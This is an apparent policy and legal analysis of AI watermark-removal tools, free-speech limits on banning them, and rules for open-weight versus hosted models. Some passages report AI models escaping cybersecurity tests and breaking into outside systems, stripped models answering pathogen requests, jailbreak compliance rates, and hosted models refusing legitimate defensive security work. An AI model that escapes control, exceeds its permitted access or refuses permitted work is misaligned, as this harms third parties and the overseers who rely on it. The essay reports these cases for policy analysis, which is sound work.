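The provider still has to respond to new tools, at least if it has signed the EU code. The code has signatories test their marks against plausible real-world attacks and encourages them to update their threat assessments frequently. A removal tool with thousands of followers is a plausible threat, so Anthropic would struggle to defend its assessment if it had never tested the watermark against such tools. If the watermark failed a test, the company would have to consider whether a better method was available at a reasonable cost.

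Nobody knows how strict the authorities will be. The law firm Chamberlain Hrdlicka points out that there is no track record of what a regulator will accept as compliant marking. The code allows some gaps. According to Search Engine Journal, it doesn't require a watermark in free-form text shorter than 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words.

Around November 2026, Anthropic's list of supported models showed four older models, including Claude Opus 4.5, with only one of the three forms of marking the list covers. Anthropic was still adding support, and the EU's deadline for older systems was 2 December. If any of those models still produced unmarked text in the EU after that date, an authority would have a much simpler case against Anthropic than one based on Meyer's tool, because Anthropic would have failed to add the mark in the first place.

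### Enforcement so far

As of early December 2026, no enforcement action, formal complaint or court case against any developer of an AI watermark remover, including Meyer, appears to have become public in the EU, the UK or the United States. Four months is a short time in litigation, so the absence of cases is only weak evidence that the tools are lawful.

A paid version of a popular tool would be more likely than a free one to lead to a test case, because it would give a regulator a business and its advertising to investigate. In Britain, charging for the tool could also strengthen the public-interest case for prosecution if there were an applicable offence.

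## How do free speech and security research limit such bans?

Free speech law would probably allow a narrow ban on tools that remove AI marks, but not a ban on everything that can remove one. US courts often treat source code as speech, but they have upheld section 1201, which bans tools for breaking copyright locks, because it targets what a program does rather than the ideas in it. Model weights have a weaker claim to protection than source code, and no US appeals court appears to have ruled on them. Security research needs a separate exception because testing a watermark's durability requires trying to remove it.

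### How closely a court examines a law

A US court first decides whether the First Amendment's protection of speech covers the activity a law restricts. If it does, the court then chooses how strictly to test the law. Otherwise, the government usually needs only a rational reason for the law.

Courts apply *strict scrutiny* to most laws that restrict speech because of its message. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means, and few laws pass. Courts apply *intermediate scrutiny* when a law restricts speech only as a side effect of regulating something else. The law must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing expression, and must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. A limit on the volume of every concert in a park would face intermediate scrutiny, while a ban on protest songs would face strict scrutiny and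 almost certainly fail.

### From encryption to printed guns

Around 2000, three appeals courts considered whether code is speech. Judge Krause (2026) re-examined their decisions in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, a case about files for printing guns.

**Bernstein.** Daniel Bernstein, a professor, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, but US export rules required a licence. In 1999 a divided panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him. It reasoned that people can read source code, unlike *object code*, the machine-language version that a computer runs, and that cryptographers used source code to state ideas precisely and check each other's work. The panel gave no opinion on object code because the evidence showed no expressive uses for it. The dissenting judge regarded encryption source code as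 a building tool. The court later withdrew the decision for a rehearing that never took place, so the decision isn't binding.

Another professor, Peter Junger, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show how computers work. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code generally, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It compared code to a musical score, which musicians can read but most people can't. The court considered what the code does only when deciding how strictly to review the export rules, and it called for intermediate scrutiny. It sent the case back without deciding whether the rules met that standard.

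In *Corley*, film studios sued under section 1201 after Eric Corley's hacker magazine posted DeCSS, a program that unlocks encrypted DVDs. In 2001 the Second Circuit accepted that both source code and object code can be speech when programmers use them to communicate with each other. But it found that section 1201 applied to DeCSS only because the program could instruct a computer to decrypt a film. The court held that the law passed intermediate scrutiny and upheld an order against posting the program.

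Security researcher Matthew Green and inventor Andrew Huang challenged section 1201 itself. Green wanted to publish a book about his work, and Huang wanted to sell a device for decrypting video and publish its code. Nobody disputed that the First Amendment covers code, as Defense Distributed's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026) acknowledges. The D.C. Circuit held in 2022 that the section targets the act of circumvention, regardless of what the code communicates, and that Huang was unlikely to win under intermediate scrutiny. The government had accepted that Green's book wouldn't break the law. In 2024 the same court rejected their broader claim that section 1201 is invalid in all its applications.

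**Defense Distributed.** New Jersey made it a crime in 2018 to give unlicensed residents digital instructions that may be used to print a gun. Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes such files, argued that all code is protected speech. The Third Circuit disagreed in February 2026. It held that the First Amendment can cover code, but not "purely functional code" with no expressive purpose or use. A court has to consider:

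- the technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code
- how people use it
- who is communicating with whom, including whether the recipient is a machine
- what the code is for
- what it communicates, if anything.

The company lost because its complaint didn't explain what its files contained or how people used them. The trial judge had offered it a chance to add those facts, but it declined. The court therefore did not decide whether files for printed guns are speech.

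Krause also said that laws against distributing destructive viruses or ransomware don't automatically violate the First Amendment. Robbing a bank isn't protected speech, even if it teaches others how to rob one.

Defense Distributed has asked the Supreme Court to adopt the Junger approach. It points out that threats and incitement also have harmful effects, yet courts treat them as speech and then ask when the government may punish them. This is a good argument for asking the questions in that order, but it doesn't show that the company should win. The company also reports that a federal court in Florida adopted the five-factor test within two weeks.

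The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case in April, according to *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions* (Knapp, 2026). In September the Supreme Court told New Jersey to respond by 26 October. In *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case* (2026), the gun-rights writer Cam Edwards takes the order as a sign that at least one justice is interested. The Court doesn't appear to have announced whether it will hear the case.

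### The source code of a removal tool

A programmer who publishes readable source code for a watermark remover, with notes on how it works, has a good claim to First Amendment coverage. Under Junger, coverage would be almost automatic. In the Third Circuit, the programmer would have to show that other people read the code to learn how watermarks fail. The developer of a one-click app without source code would find it much harder to establish coverage there, because users only run the app.

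A court can uphold a ban on code even if the First Amendment covers that code. DeCSS was covered, and its publisher still lost. Preventing deception is an important government interest, so the outcome would depend largely on how many legitimate tools a ban included. California's early draft of AB 3211, which applied to any tool *capable* of removing a watermark, would probably have burdened far more speech than necessary. The later draft, which applied only to tools designed mainly for deceptive removal, would have had a much better chance of surviving a challenge.

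A ban on removing AI marks could restrict what people do with their own writing, whereas section 1201 deals with access to other people's work, such as a locked film. US law gives considerable protection to anonymous writing. In 1995, for example, the Supreme Court struck down an Ohio ban on anonymous campaign leaflets. A writer could similarly argue that the state may not force them to disclose that they used AI. A ban that applied only to deceptive removal would avoid most of this objection.

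### An advertisement for the tool

Advertising has less protection than other speech. Under a 1980 Supreme Court decision, the government may ban advertisements that are misleading or promote illegal products, while courts apply a form of intermediate scrutiny to restrictions on truthful advertising of a lawful product.

A state that lawfully banned a watermark remover could also ban advertisements for it, but it would have more trouble banning truthful advertisements for a legal tool. A court may also use an advertisement as evidence of a tool's purpose, as section 1201's marketing test requires, without treating the advertisement itself as the offence.

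An unpaid blogger who recommends a remover isn't advertising in this sense and has stronger protection. The Corley courts came close to restricting such recommendations when they barred the magazine from linking to sites that offered DeCSS. But the trial judge limited liability for linking to people who knew that a site offered an unlawful tool and linked to it to spread the tool.

### A file of weights

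Weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read as a programmer reads a program, and they are neither source code nor object code. *Securing the Weights* (Trevino and Nikolich, 2026) argues that they shouldn't receive First Amendment protection. An article on the legal site Lawfare also argues against protecting them, and discusses Bernstein's distinction between code that people read and code that only machines run.

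The Third Circuit's factors mostly favour this view. A typical user downloads the weights, loads them into software and asks for a picture, without learning anything from the numbers. Krause's comparison of functional code to aeronautical charts also fits weights quite well. The charts contain information, but courts have treated them as technical tools, like a compass.

Open Future's *Code is speech, and speech is free* argues instead that models contain and communicate ideas, so limits on sharing them interfere with the freedom of researchers and developers, though that freedom isn't absolute. Researchers do learn from weights by measuring and altering them, but that alone doesn't make weights speech, since geologists also learn from rocks, which aren't speech.

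A better reply is that people use models to speak and to find information. In 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the ink and paper that newspapers used, though neither is speech. A ban on publishing the weights of text models could similarly restrict expression. Another Lawfare article argues that rules aimed at language models should face strict scrutiny, but accepts that governments can regulate AI systems. It says lawmakers should specify whether they are regulating a system's inputs, outputs, algorithms or weights.

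Two organisations raised free speech concerns in 2024, when a US government agency asked for comments on open-weight models. Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argued that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict the publication and use of open models. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) said more cautiously that the government may need to tailor its measures to the First Amendment.

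The breadth of a ban may therefore matter more than whether weights count as speech. A law against publishing any capable text model would affect much lawful expression, but a law against weights fine-tuned specifically to erase watermarks would affect very little. The narrower law could probably pass intermediate scrutiny even if a court treated weights as speech. A requirement that developers test a model before publishing its weights falls between the two. A court might uphold it as a safety rule, or distrust it as a licensing requirement for publication, like the export rules in Bernstein.

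### Proportionality in Europe

A toolmaker in the European Union has less need to prove that code is speech, because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also protects scientific research and the freedom to run a business. Any limit on these rights must be proportionate. A court asks whether the measure can achieve a legitimate aim, whether a milder measure would achieve it about as well, and whether the burden is excessive compared with the benefit.

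A ban on every program that can remove an AI mark would pass the first step, because it would prevent some removals. It would probably fail the second, because a narrower ban on tools built for deceptive removal would cover most of the worrying cases without banning photo editors. A criminal ban would also have to define the offence clearly enough for programmers to know what they may publish.

An unclear offence can evidently discourage lawful work even when nobody enforces it. Since August 2007, section 202c of Germany's criminal code has punished people who prepare certain computer crimes by making or supplying programs "whose purpose" is to commit them. The offence alarmed security companies, and many announced that they were leaving the country. *German hacker-tool law snares...no-one* (Rasch, 2009) reports that there had still been no prosecutions by June 2009.

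Three people complained to Germany's Constitutional Court in *BVerfG 2 BvR 2233/07* (2009). One managed a firm that tested clients' computers by attacking them, sometimes with malicious programs from dubious online forums. Another, a professor in Berlin, gave students security tools such as nmap, which examines computers over a network, and knew that a few students had misused them. The third, a Linux user, feared that merely installing nmap was a crime.

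The court dismissed all three complaints in May 2009 because the offence didn't cover what the complainants did. It held that "purpose" means more than suitability, or even special suitability, for crime. Someone must have developed or modified the program intending it to be used for one of the listed offences. That intention must also be outwardly visible, for example in the program's design or in marketing clearly aimed at illegal use. Dual-use tools such as nmap therefore fell outside the offence.

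The testing firm's malicious programs might have met that definition, but the firm had its clients' permission, so it wasn't preparing a crime. The court said the firm could obtain such programs for this work even if other users on the same forums probably had bad intentions.

The court relied on the wording and history of the offence, and on the constitutional rule that judges may not extend a criminal law beyond its words. It therefore didn't need to decide whether the offence was disproportionate, as the professor had argued.

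The same reading of a ban on mark removal would protect a photo editor and most programs for testing watermarks, but it would protect a tool like Guillaume Meyer's much less, because he openly offers it for removing Claude's watermark. Section 202c doesn't cover that purpose, since removing a watermark from your own text isn't one of the listed crimes. If a new law prohibited the removal itself, the tool's description would be strong evidence against its maker.

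### What researchers may do under section 1201

Independent tests of AI marks matter because they can give worse results than the developers' own tests, as happened with OpenStamp. Other researchers can check such a result most easily by running the same attack, which requires the tool as well as the paper.

Section 1201 has two permanent exceptions for security research. The *encryption research* exception lets people bypass access controls to study flaws in encryption. They must have obtained the encrypted copy lawfully, need the bypass for their research, and have made a good-faith effort to get permission. A court also considers their training, whether they told the copyright owner what they found, and whether the way they published it advances knowledge or helps infringers. The *security testing* exception covers good-faith testing of a computer or network, but only if the owner or operator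 authorises it.

Both exceptions allow some circumvention tools. Encryption researchers may build a tool for their own research and give it to collaborators or people who will verify the results. Security testers may distribute tools made solely for authorised testing. Neither exception clearly covers a researcher who posts a circumvention tool for anyone to download.

Since 2015, the exemptions that the Librarian of Congress issues every three years have covered much good-faith security research on lawfully acquired devices. But they protect only users, because the statute expressly bars them as a defence to a claim about supplying tools. A university team may therefore be allowed to break a lock but have to write its own program to do it, which favours well-staffed laboratories over people who could run a test but not program it.

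In the 2024 round, petitioners asked for an exemption for research into bias, harmful output and other faults in generative AI. The Copyright Office advised against it, and the Librarian followed that advice. The office recognised the value of the research but concluded that section 1201 wasn't the main obstacle to it. Researchers feared that AI companies would close their accounts or sue them for breaking terms of service, and an exemption from section 1201 would prevent neither. The office also doubted that some common techniques, such as writing prompts that get round a model's refusals, count as circumvention at all.

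That reasoning was sound, but it did not solve the researchers' problem. The Librarian could adopt a new exemption when the 2024 exemptions expire in October 2027, but it would cover only testing, and only where section 1201 applied.

### A safe harbour for AI testers

A *safe harbour* is a promise that people who meet certain conditions won't face specified legal consequences. In March 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed two for AI research. Under the legal safe harbour, AI companies would promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith and follow rules on disclosing their findings. Under the technical one, companies would also stop closing those researchers' accounts, and could let universities or other independent bodies decide who qualifies. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

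These were requests for voluntary promises, which would bind only the companies that made them. Prosecutors, copyright owners and other AI companies could still act against researchers. Only legislation could give researchers general protection.

Open-weight models remove part of the problem, because a researcher with a downloaded copy has no account to lose and doesn't need the developer's cooperation. A badly drafted ban on removal tools could take away some of that freedom. For instance, the COPIED Act's exception for large platforms' own security research wouldn't help an outsider who wanted to publish a test of someone else's marks.

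**False claims of research** could let people abuse a safe harbour. For example, a person caught selling a watermark remover to fraudsters could call it a testing tool. Courts can deal with many such claims by looking at what the person did. In the DVD case, the trial judge rejected both research defences, partly because the defendants weren't doing good-faith encryption research. Since 2022, the US Justice Department has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law, but under that policy merely claiming to do research gives no protection.

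Lawmakers could also approve researchers in advance. This makes sense for tests that might produce child sexual abuse material, because even possessing the results can be a crime. Britain announced in November 2025 that it would let designated AI developers and child-safety organisations carry out such tests. Advance approval seems excessive for watermark tests, since it would exclude many hobbyists and small security firms, and a failed test produces, at worst, an unmarked picture.

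Conditions on conduct would suit watermark research better. The law could require testers to work on their own content, report serious flaws to the developer first, and avoid promoting the tool for deception. An unpaid researcher could meet these conditions without a lawyer, while a fraudster would struggle to show that they had met them.

People can misuse a tool that was published for honest research. Security researchers often give a company time to fix a flaw, commonly 90 days, before they publish the details. This delay works for a hosted model but poorly for an open-weight one, because the developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. A law could let researchers share an attack with other testers immediately and publish the results without the tool, but outsiders would then be less able to check the evidence.

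## Should open releases meet the same safeguards as hosted models?

Open-weight models can't have all the safeguards of hosted ones, but a government could require their developers to pass the same safety tests before release. Most people in the public debate accept some testing of the most capable models. They disagree about what should happen when a model is safe only if nobody removes its safeguards, and about whether withholding one model achieves much when similar ones are already available from China. As of early December 2026, no US federal law requires such tests for either kind of model.

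### One limit, two results

Requiring identical controls would ban open weights, because people can run a downloaded model without an account that the developer could monitor or close. A rule could instead set the same limit for both on the risk that remains after safeguards, but it would often be stricter for open releases.

Suppose a regulator allows a model to have a risk score of up to 2 after safeguards. A host's filters, monitoring and account bans remove 90% of a model's risk, while the safeguards in published weights remove only 20%, because people strip them out. A model with a risk of 10 before safeguards has 1 left if hosted and 8 left if open, so its developer may host it but not publish its weights. A model that starts at 2 passes either way, and one that starts at 30 fails either way. With these figures, the form of release changes the result only for models that start between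 2.5 and 20.

Nobody can measure real risk that precisely. But much of the dispute is about whether today's best open models have reached the range where the form of release matters.

### The same duties for both

MacCarthy considers publishing weights a business decision that shouldn't affect a company's duty to make its model acceptably safe. His best example is Meta, whose hosted model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet and altered another company's internal systems during a cybersecurity test. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, and MacCarthy thinks it would make no sense to excuse that version from testing because its weights would be public.

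Testing an open model's safeguards can reduce the danger that it attacks outside systems by mistake. This can happen even when everyone involved is honest, and most businesses that download a model don't want to remove its safeguards. Testing does much less to stop people who want help with an attack. The usual objection, that testing is pointless because anyone can remove the safeguards, overlooks accidents. MacCarthy's reply to it is that people can also strip safeguards from hosted models, but this is only partly convincing because a host can notice the attempt and stop it.

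Anthropic takes a similar position on testing. In July 2026, amid reports that US officials might bar American companies from using Chinese open-weight models, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Anthropic had never advocated banning open weights. He called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wants mandatory pre-release tests for every sufficiently capable model, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons and whether the model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. He suspects that open models carry more risk, but wants to use the tests to determine whether they do.

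The *Advanced AI Framework* that Anthropic (2026) published in June has no separate rule for open weights, but two of its general rules would still affect them. The first would require a developer to publish new safety documentation when it releases a model under materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier one, which would normally include publishing the weights of a hosted model. The second would let a government agency act if an assessment found that a model "as deployed" posed a significant risk of catastrophe even with its active safeguards. A developer couldn't count filters on its own server as safeguards for copies that run elsewhere.

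### Stricter conditions for stronger models

In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, propose tiered requirements. A weak model would face few conditions, a stronger one would need more safeguards, and some weights might go only to verified users for approved purposes.

The proposal ties release to how well society could cope with misuse. If every company that makes synthetic DNA screened its orders properly, a model with some knowledge of virology would be less dangerous, and its developer might be free to publish it. A model that is too risky to publish now could therefore become acceptable later.

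Supporters of a shared standard object that each developer currently decides alone whether its model is safe enough to release openly. OpenAI released gpt-oss in 2025 after concluding from its own hostile fine-tuning tests that the model wasn't "substantially" more dangerous than existing ones. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. A shared standard would at least let outsiders compare such decisions.

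The proposal's main weakness is that nobody has yet written the thresholds, as its authors largely accept. Restricting weights to verified users is also unreliable, as the leak of Meta's first LLaMA model showed.

### The case for restraint

On 24 July 2026 Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, shared an industry letter titled *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. It began with 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, Mozilla and Hugging Face. OpenAI and Google soon joined, and the list reached 77 within four days, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*.

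The signatories asked the US government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They argued that open weights strengthen competition, free customers from dependence on one supplier, and give defenders the same kind of tools as attackers. They pointed out that closed systems can fail too, and that outsiders may not be able to see why. They wanted the government to help start-ups and researchers get computing power, and to invest in shared evaluation methods.

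The letter's word "premature" allows for later restrictions, so the letter is closer to Anthropic's position than the publicity suggested. Amodei agreed with much of it but rejected its claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers.

The White House seems to have gone further than the letter asked. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary programme in which developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to their most capable models before release. MacCarthy reported in August that the programme "apparently" leaves out open-weight models, and he partly credits a campaign by Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, a group of nearly 200 start-ups. The exclusion is uncertain because the administration hadn't publicly described the programme's contents by then, according to MeriTalk's *Senate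 Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*.

If MacCarthy is right, the exclusion is hard to defend on safety grounds. Examining a model before release is most useful when nobody can withdraw it afterwards, and a voluntary programme doesn't force anyone to delay.

### Duties for whoever has control

Dries Buytaert, the founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, proposes dividing the duties in *Responsibility follows control*, on dri.es. Model developers would be responsible for testing and for the decision to release. Hosting sites would be responsible for showing where files came from and whether anyone has tampered with them. Firms that build products with the model would be responsible for what it can access, and users for deliberate misuse.

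He reasons that a model by itself only produces output. A model inside a coding tool may write a command that deletes a database, but the command runs only if the tool and the database allow it. The firm that set those permissions could have prevented the damage, whether or not the model's weights were public.

Buytaert once wanted something like drug approval for important software. He now prefers the way governments regulate cars, with safety standards for manufacturers, tests for drivers, and liquor licences that bars can lose. Drugs are approved for specific uses, but people use a general-purpose model for almost anything.

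He would let a government block a release only if it had clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open model met the first condition, but he thought one eventually would.

### Paying for openness with legal protection

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes encouraging open releases by offering laboratories protection from antitrust law. Leading American laboratories want this protection so that they can cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. Under the proposal, laboratories would receive it if they committed to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, each after an independent risk evaluation.

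A release schedule would help firms that want to build on American models but don't know whether another is coming. It would also put pressure on the evaluator, because a failed test could disrupt those firms' plans and put the laboratory's legal protection in doubt. The law would need to say that a laboratory keeps its protection when it withholds a model that fails the test.

The institute accepts that few models may be suitable. A suitable model would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese models and safe enough to publish, without giving away the laboratories' most valuable technology.

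### How much risk do open weights add?

The usual measure is *marginal risk*, the danger a release adds beyond what people can already do with hosted models, other open models and ordinary tools such as web search. In a 2023 policy brief based on this idea, researchers led by Rishi Bommasani at Stanford found limited evidence of added danger and advised against blanket restrictions.

Suppose 1,000 people attempt an attack, and 20 would succeed with the tools they already have. If a new open model raises that to 23, its marginal risk is the 3 additional successful attacks.

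But each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Ten releases that each add 3 successes raise the total from 20 to 50, yet each looks minor when judged alone. Özcan and colleagues similarly complain that OpenAI judged the safety of gpt-oss against "a moving target". A fixed baseline, such as the tools available in 2024, would reveal the cumulative rise. It could lead a government to block a model when an equally capable one is already available, though, which would prevent very little. A moving baseline therefore makes more sense for deciding on a single release, and a fixed one for deciding whether society needs better defences.

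Open models are now close behind hosted ones. According to the Manhattan Institute, the UK's AI Security Institute found that the best open Chinese models trail the leading closed models by four to seven months on cybersecurity tasks, compared with six to ten months in 2025. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI published Kimi K3, which scored about three points below the best closed model on one widely used index. The 2023 finding of limited added danger was based on much weaker models, so it provides little evidence about today's.

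Newer evidence of misuse is often anecdotal. MacCarthy describes how Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a non-profit, told a Chinese open model with its safeguards removed that he wanted to start a pandemic and asked how to make poliovirus, and the model answered. This shows that a stripped model won't refuse, but not whether the instructions would work or whether a web search would have been just as useful. A proper test would compare people who use the model with similar people who don't.

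The evidence on sexual images is stronger. Casper and colleagues reported that modified open-weight models have been used to make synthetic child sexual abuse material, so an argument about marginal risk that works for a text model may fail for an image model.

Openness also has safety benefits. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. When Hugging Face's staff asked leading hosted models to help analyse the attack, the models' safeguards blocked the requests, so the staff used GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. The London law firm Mishcon de Reya, which uses open models in its own security work, discusses the case in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026) and concludes that a host's safeguards can leave the defender with weaker tools than the attacker.

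That is a good argument for giving defenders capable tools, but public weights aren't the only way. A host could switch off some refusals for security teams it has vetted, and Mishcon de Reya itself favours tiered access with accountability. Local models would still have an advantage when a team can't send its data to anyone else.

The balance between attackers and defenders may also differ between fields. A company can often repair a software flaw within days of learning about it. Amodei worries that a capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing and distributing a defence would take years. If he is right, open weights could, on balance, help defenders in cybersecurity but attackers in biology. Evaluators would then have to judge a general-purpose model by the field where its release would do the most harm, or ask the developer to remove data about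 that field from the training set.

### One country's rules and another country's models

An American rule that bound only American laboratories would miss much of the market. The Manhattan Institute reports that Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones. Developers had also made more than 150,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models, 2.6 times as many as of Meta's. The institute also reports that by April 2026 Chinese laboratories handled over 45% of the weekly traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models. These figures cover only one download site and one traffic service, but Chinese models have a large share of both.

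MacCarthy would require every model, foreign or domestic, to meet US safety rules to enter the American market. He thinks this would also give China a reason to cooperate on safety.

Amodei doubts that barring American businesses from using Chinese models would make anyone safer, because people planning attacks "are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses". He would instead restrict the sale of advanced chips to China, act against large-scale copying of American models, and seek a worldwide testing system that includes China. He thinks China might cooperate against biological weapons because they threaten it too.

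The two are partly talking about different dangers. If MacCarthy's rule kept an unsafe model out of American companies, it would prevent accidents there and reduce casual misuse, but it wouldn't stop a determined attacker who already has a copy.

Open-weight models need not have weak safeguards. A US government centre tested DeepSeek's models in 2025 and found that the most secure of them complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used common tricks, compared with 8% for American reference models. But OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss resisted hijacking attempts at least as well as every DeepSeek model. The Manhattan Institute suggests that China may have made its models easy to trick on purpose, but such tests can't establish intent. The results matter most to firms that build products on these models, since a malicious user can train the refusals away anyway.

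A poorly run system of controls can also drive customers abroad. In August 2026, five Democratic senators objected to sudden restrictions on hosted American models, complaining that the administration's "ad hoc and unpredictable approach" increased the incentive to adopt Chinese open-weight models (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, *Senate AI Model Access Letter*, 2026). Published criteria and fixed deadlines would address part of that objection for both open and hosted models.

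Even a rule that works perfectly in one country may only delay the spread of a model's capabilities. If the United States kept a model's weights private, a Chinese laboratory might publish equally capable ones six months later. That delay could be long enough to repair many of the software flaws the model can find, but probably not to develop and stockpile a vaccine.

### Who would gain from new duties

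Testing costs about the same for small companies as for large ones. If it cost $5 million a year, a company earning $10 billion would spend 0.05% of its revenue on it, and one earning $20 million would spend 25%. Critics of Anthropic therefore suspect it of using safety to burden smaller competitors.

Anthropic's framework covers only developers whose models take more than 10^25 operations to train and who either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Mishcon de Reya calls this the right structure but doesn't think AI laboratories should set the thresholds alone.

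The exemption spares a start-up the direct cost of the rules but does not address its dependence on larger companies. A ten-person firm that builds its product on a free model from Meta would have no testing duty, but it might have to pay for a hosted model if the rules led Meta to stop publishing weights. The Little Tech Association made a similar argument against banning Chinese models, which many start-ups use because they are cheap.

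A small laboratory could also copy a stronger model cheaply and publish dangerous weights without reaching a financial threshold. Anthropic accepts that training costs may fall and suggests eventually using a threshold based on what models can do.

Amodei also argues that open weights spread power only a bit better than closed models, because they shift it to whoever has the most computing capacity (Fortune, 2026). He has a point about the largest models, since the files for Kimi K3 come to about 1.56 terabytes, far more than an ordinary home computer can load into memory. But any company with enough servers can offer an open model, and the Manhattan Institute argues that competition among those companies pushes prices down toward the cost of computing. Open weights therefore weaken the developer's hold over its customers, but do less to limit the power of companies that own data centres.

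Almost everyone in this dispute has a stake in the outcome. Nvidia sells the chips on which people run their own models, Meta and Mistral publish open weights, and the investment firms that signed the letter fund start-ups that want cheap models. Anthropic's products compete with free ones, and it spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). These interests don't make their arguments wrong, but they are a reason for somebody else to set the thresholds and run the tests.

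There is little evidence on whether safeguard requirements reduce the number of developers. The EU has been able to enforce its rules for general-purpose models only since August 2026, which is too recent to show an effect.

### Can anyone enforce rules further down the chain?

Buytaert's approach depends on whether authorities can find and influence the people who modify and use a model. As with the EU's marking duty, that is realistic for a firm with customers and a bank account, but much less so for a private user or a pseudonymous hobbyist.

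Punishing users afterwards is also a poor remedy for a catastrophe. Prison may deter a fraudster, but it is unlikely to deter somebody who wants to start a pandemic. Buytaert accepts that publishing the weights may be anyone's last chance for meaningful control, which is why he would let governments block a release at all.

But his second condition could make that power almost unusable. A government would have to show that blocking the release would meaningfully reduce the danger. If it expected a comparable Chinese model within six months, the developer could argue that a ban would only delay the danger. Buytaert would need to say whether a delay counts as a meaningful reduction.

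Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that rules on the use of AI can burden its development as much as rules on models do, because businesses that face compliance costs adopt less AI. They propose regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful systems. That would cover Meta, but not someone outside the company who removes the safeguards from one of its models.

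Courts might eventually fill part of the gap. Mishcon de Reya notes that there is no precedent on whether a company is negligent if it publishes weights that later enable a large attack. A developer can't predict the outcome of such a case, and even a successful claim would come after the harm.

It therefore makes sense to put different duties on different people. A firm that sells an app can control what the app does, but a rule about filtering training data has to apply to the original developer.

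### What the US government has done so far

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), whose consultation had drawn free speech objections, published its report on open-weight models. It recommended that the government collect evidence and watch for growing risks, but not restrict open weights yet.

The Commerce Department took a similar approach in January 2025, when it issued export controls on the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. The rule exempted published weights. A company would have needed a licence to send such a model's weights to many countries, but could have posted them online without one. The department announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, shortly before most companies had to comply.

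Export controls returned in June 2026, again for hosted models. The department forced Anthropic to cut off access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, then lifted the controls at the end of the month, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). The government could force the cutoff only because Anthropic controlled the servers the models ran on. Hosted models have so far faced more drastic federal action than open-weight models, partly because their developers can cut off access.

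### How the bills would treat published weights

The U.S. House's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, clearly covers open releases. It defines deploying a model as making it available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". It also lists releasing weights as an example of a substantial modification, so a company that hosted a model and later published its weights would have to assess and disclose the risks again.

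The bill would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties, such as publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risk and hiring an outside auditor, would apply only to developers that have earned over $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years. This would exempt hobbyists, but also a laboratory that trained a strong open model for $900 million and spent little else. The regulator could raise these thresholds but not lower them, which seems backwards if training becomes cheaper.

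Two other definitions would matter for open weights. Under the first, a developer has reduced a model's risk enough if the expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk, so an open developer could count wider access as a benefit. Under the second, *unauthorised* modification of a model's weights is an incident that developers must monitor for. Removing the safeguards from a model whose licence permits changes probably isn't unauthorised, so it would count as an incident only if it led to catastrophic harm or another listed event.

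The FRONTIER Act deals with mass casualties and billion-dollar losses, not with marks or sexual deepfakes. But its sponsors took it from a larger draft that would have overridden parts of California's marking law for three years, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

By 4 December the bill had been revised and had two main competing bills. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* compares the three. All would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before an advanced model's release. If "release" included publishing weights, the model would be checked while the developer still controlled every copy. The approval requirement would also resemble a licence to publish, so a free speech challenge would be likely.

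The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against other people. Applying that liability to open-weight models would raise the question of whether a copy that someone has retrained is still the original developer's model.

Anthropic's draft bill became public in October. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, describes no separate rule for open weights. The government could block a model only by persuading a federal judge in Washington that it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control.

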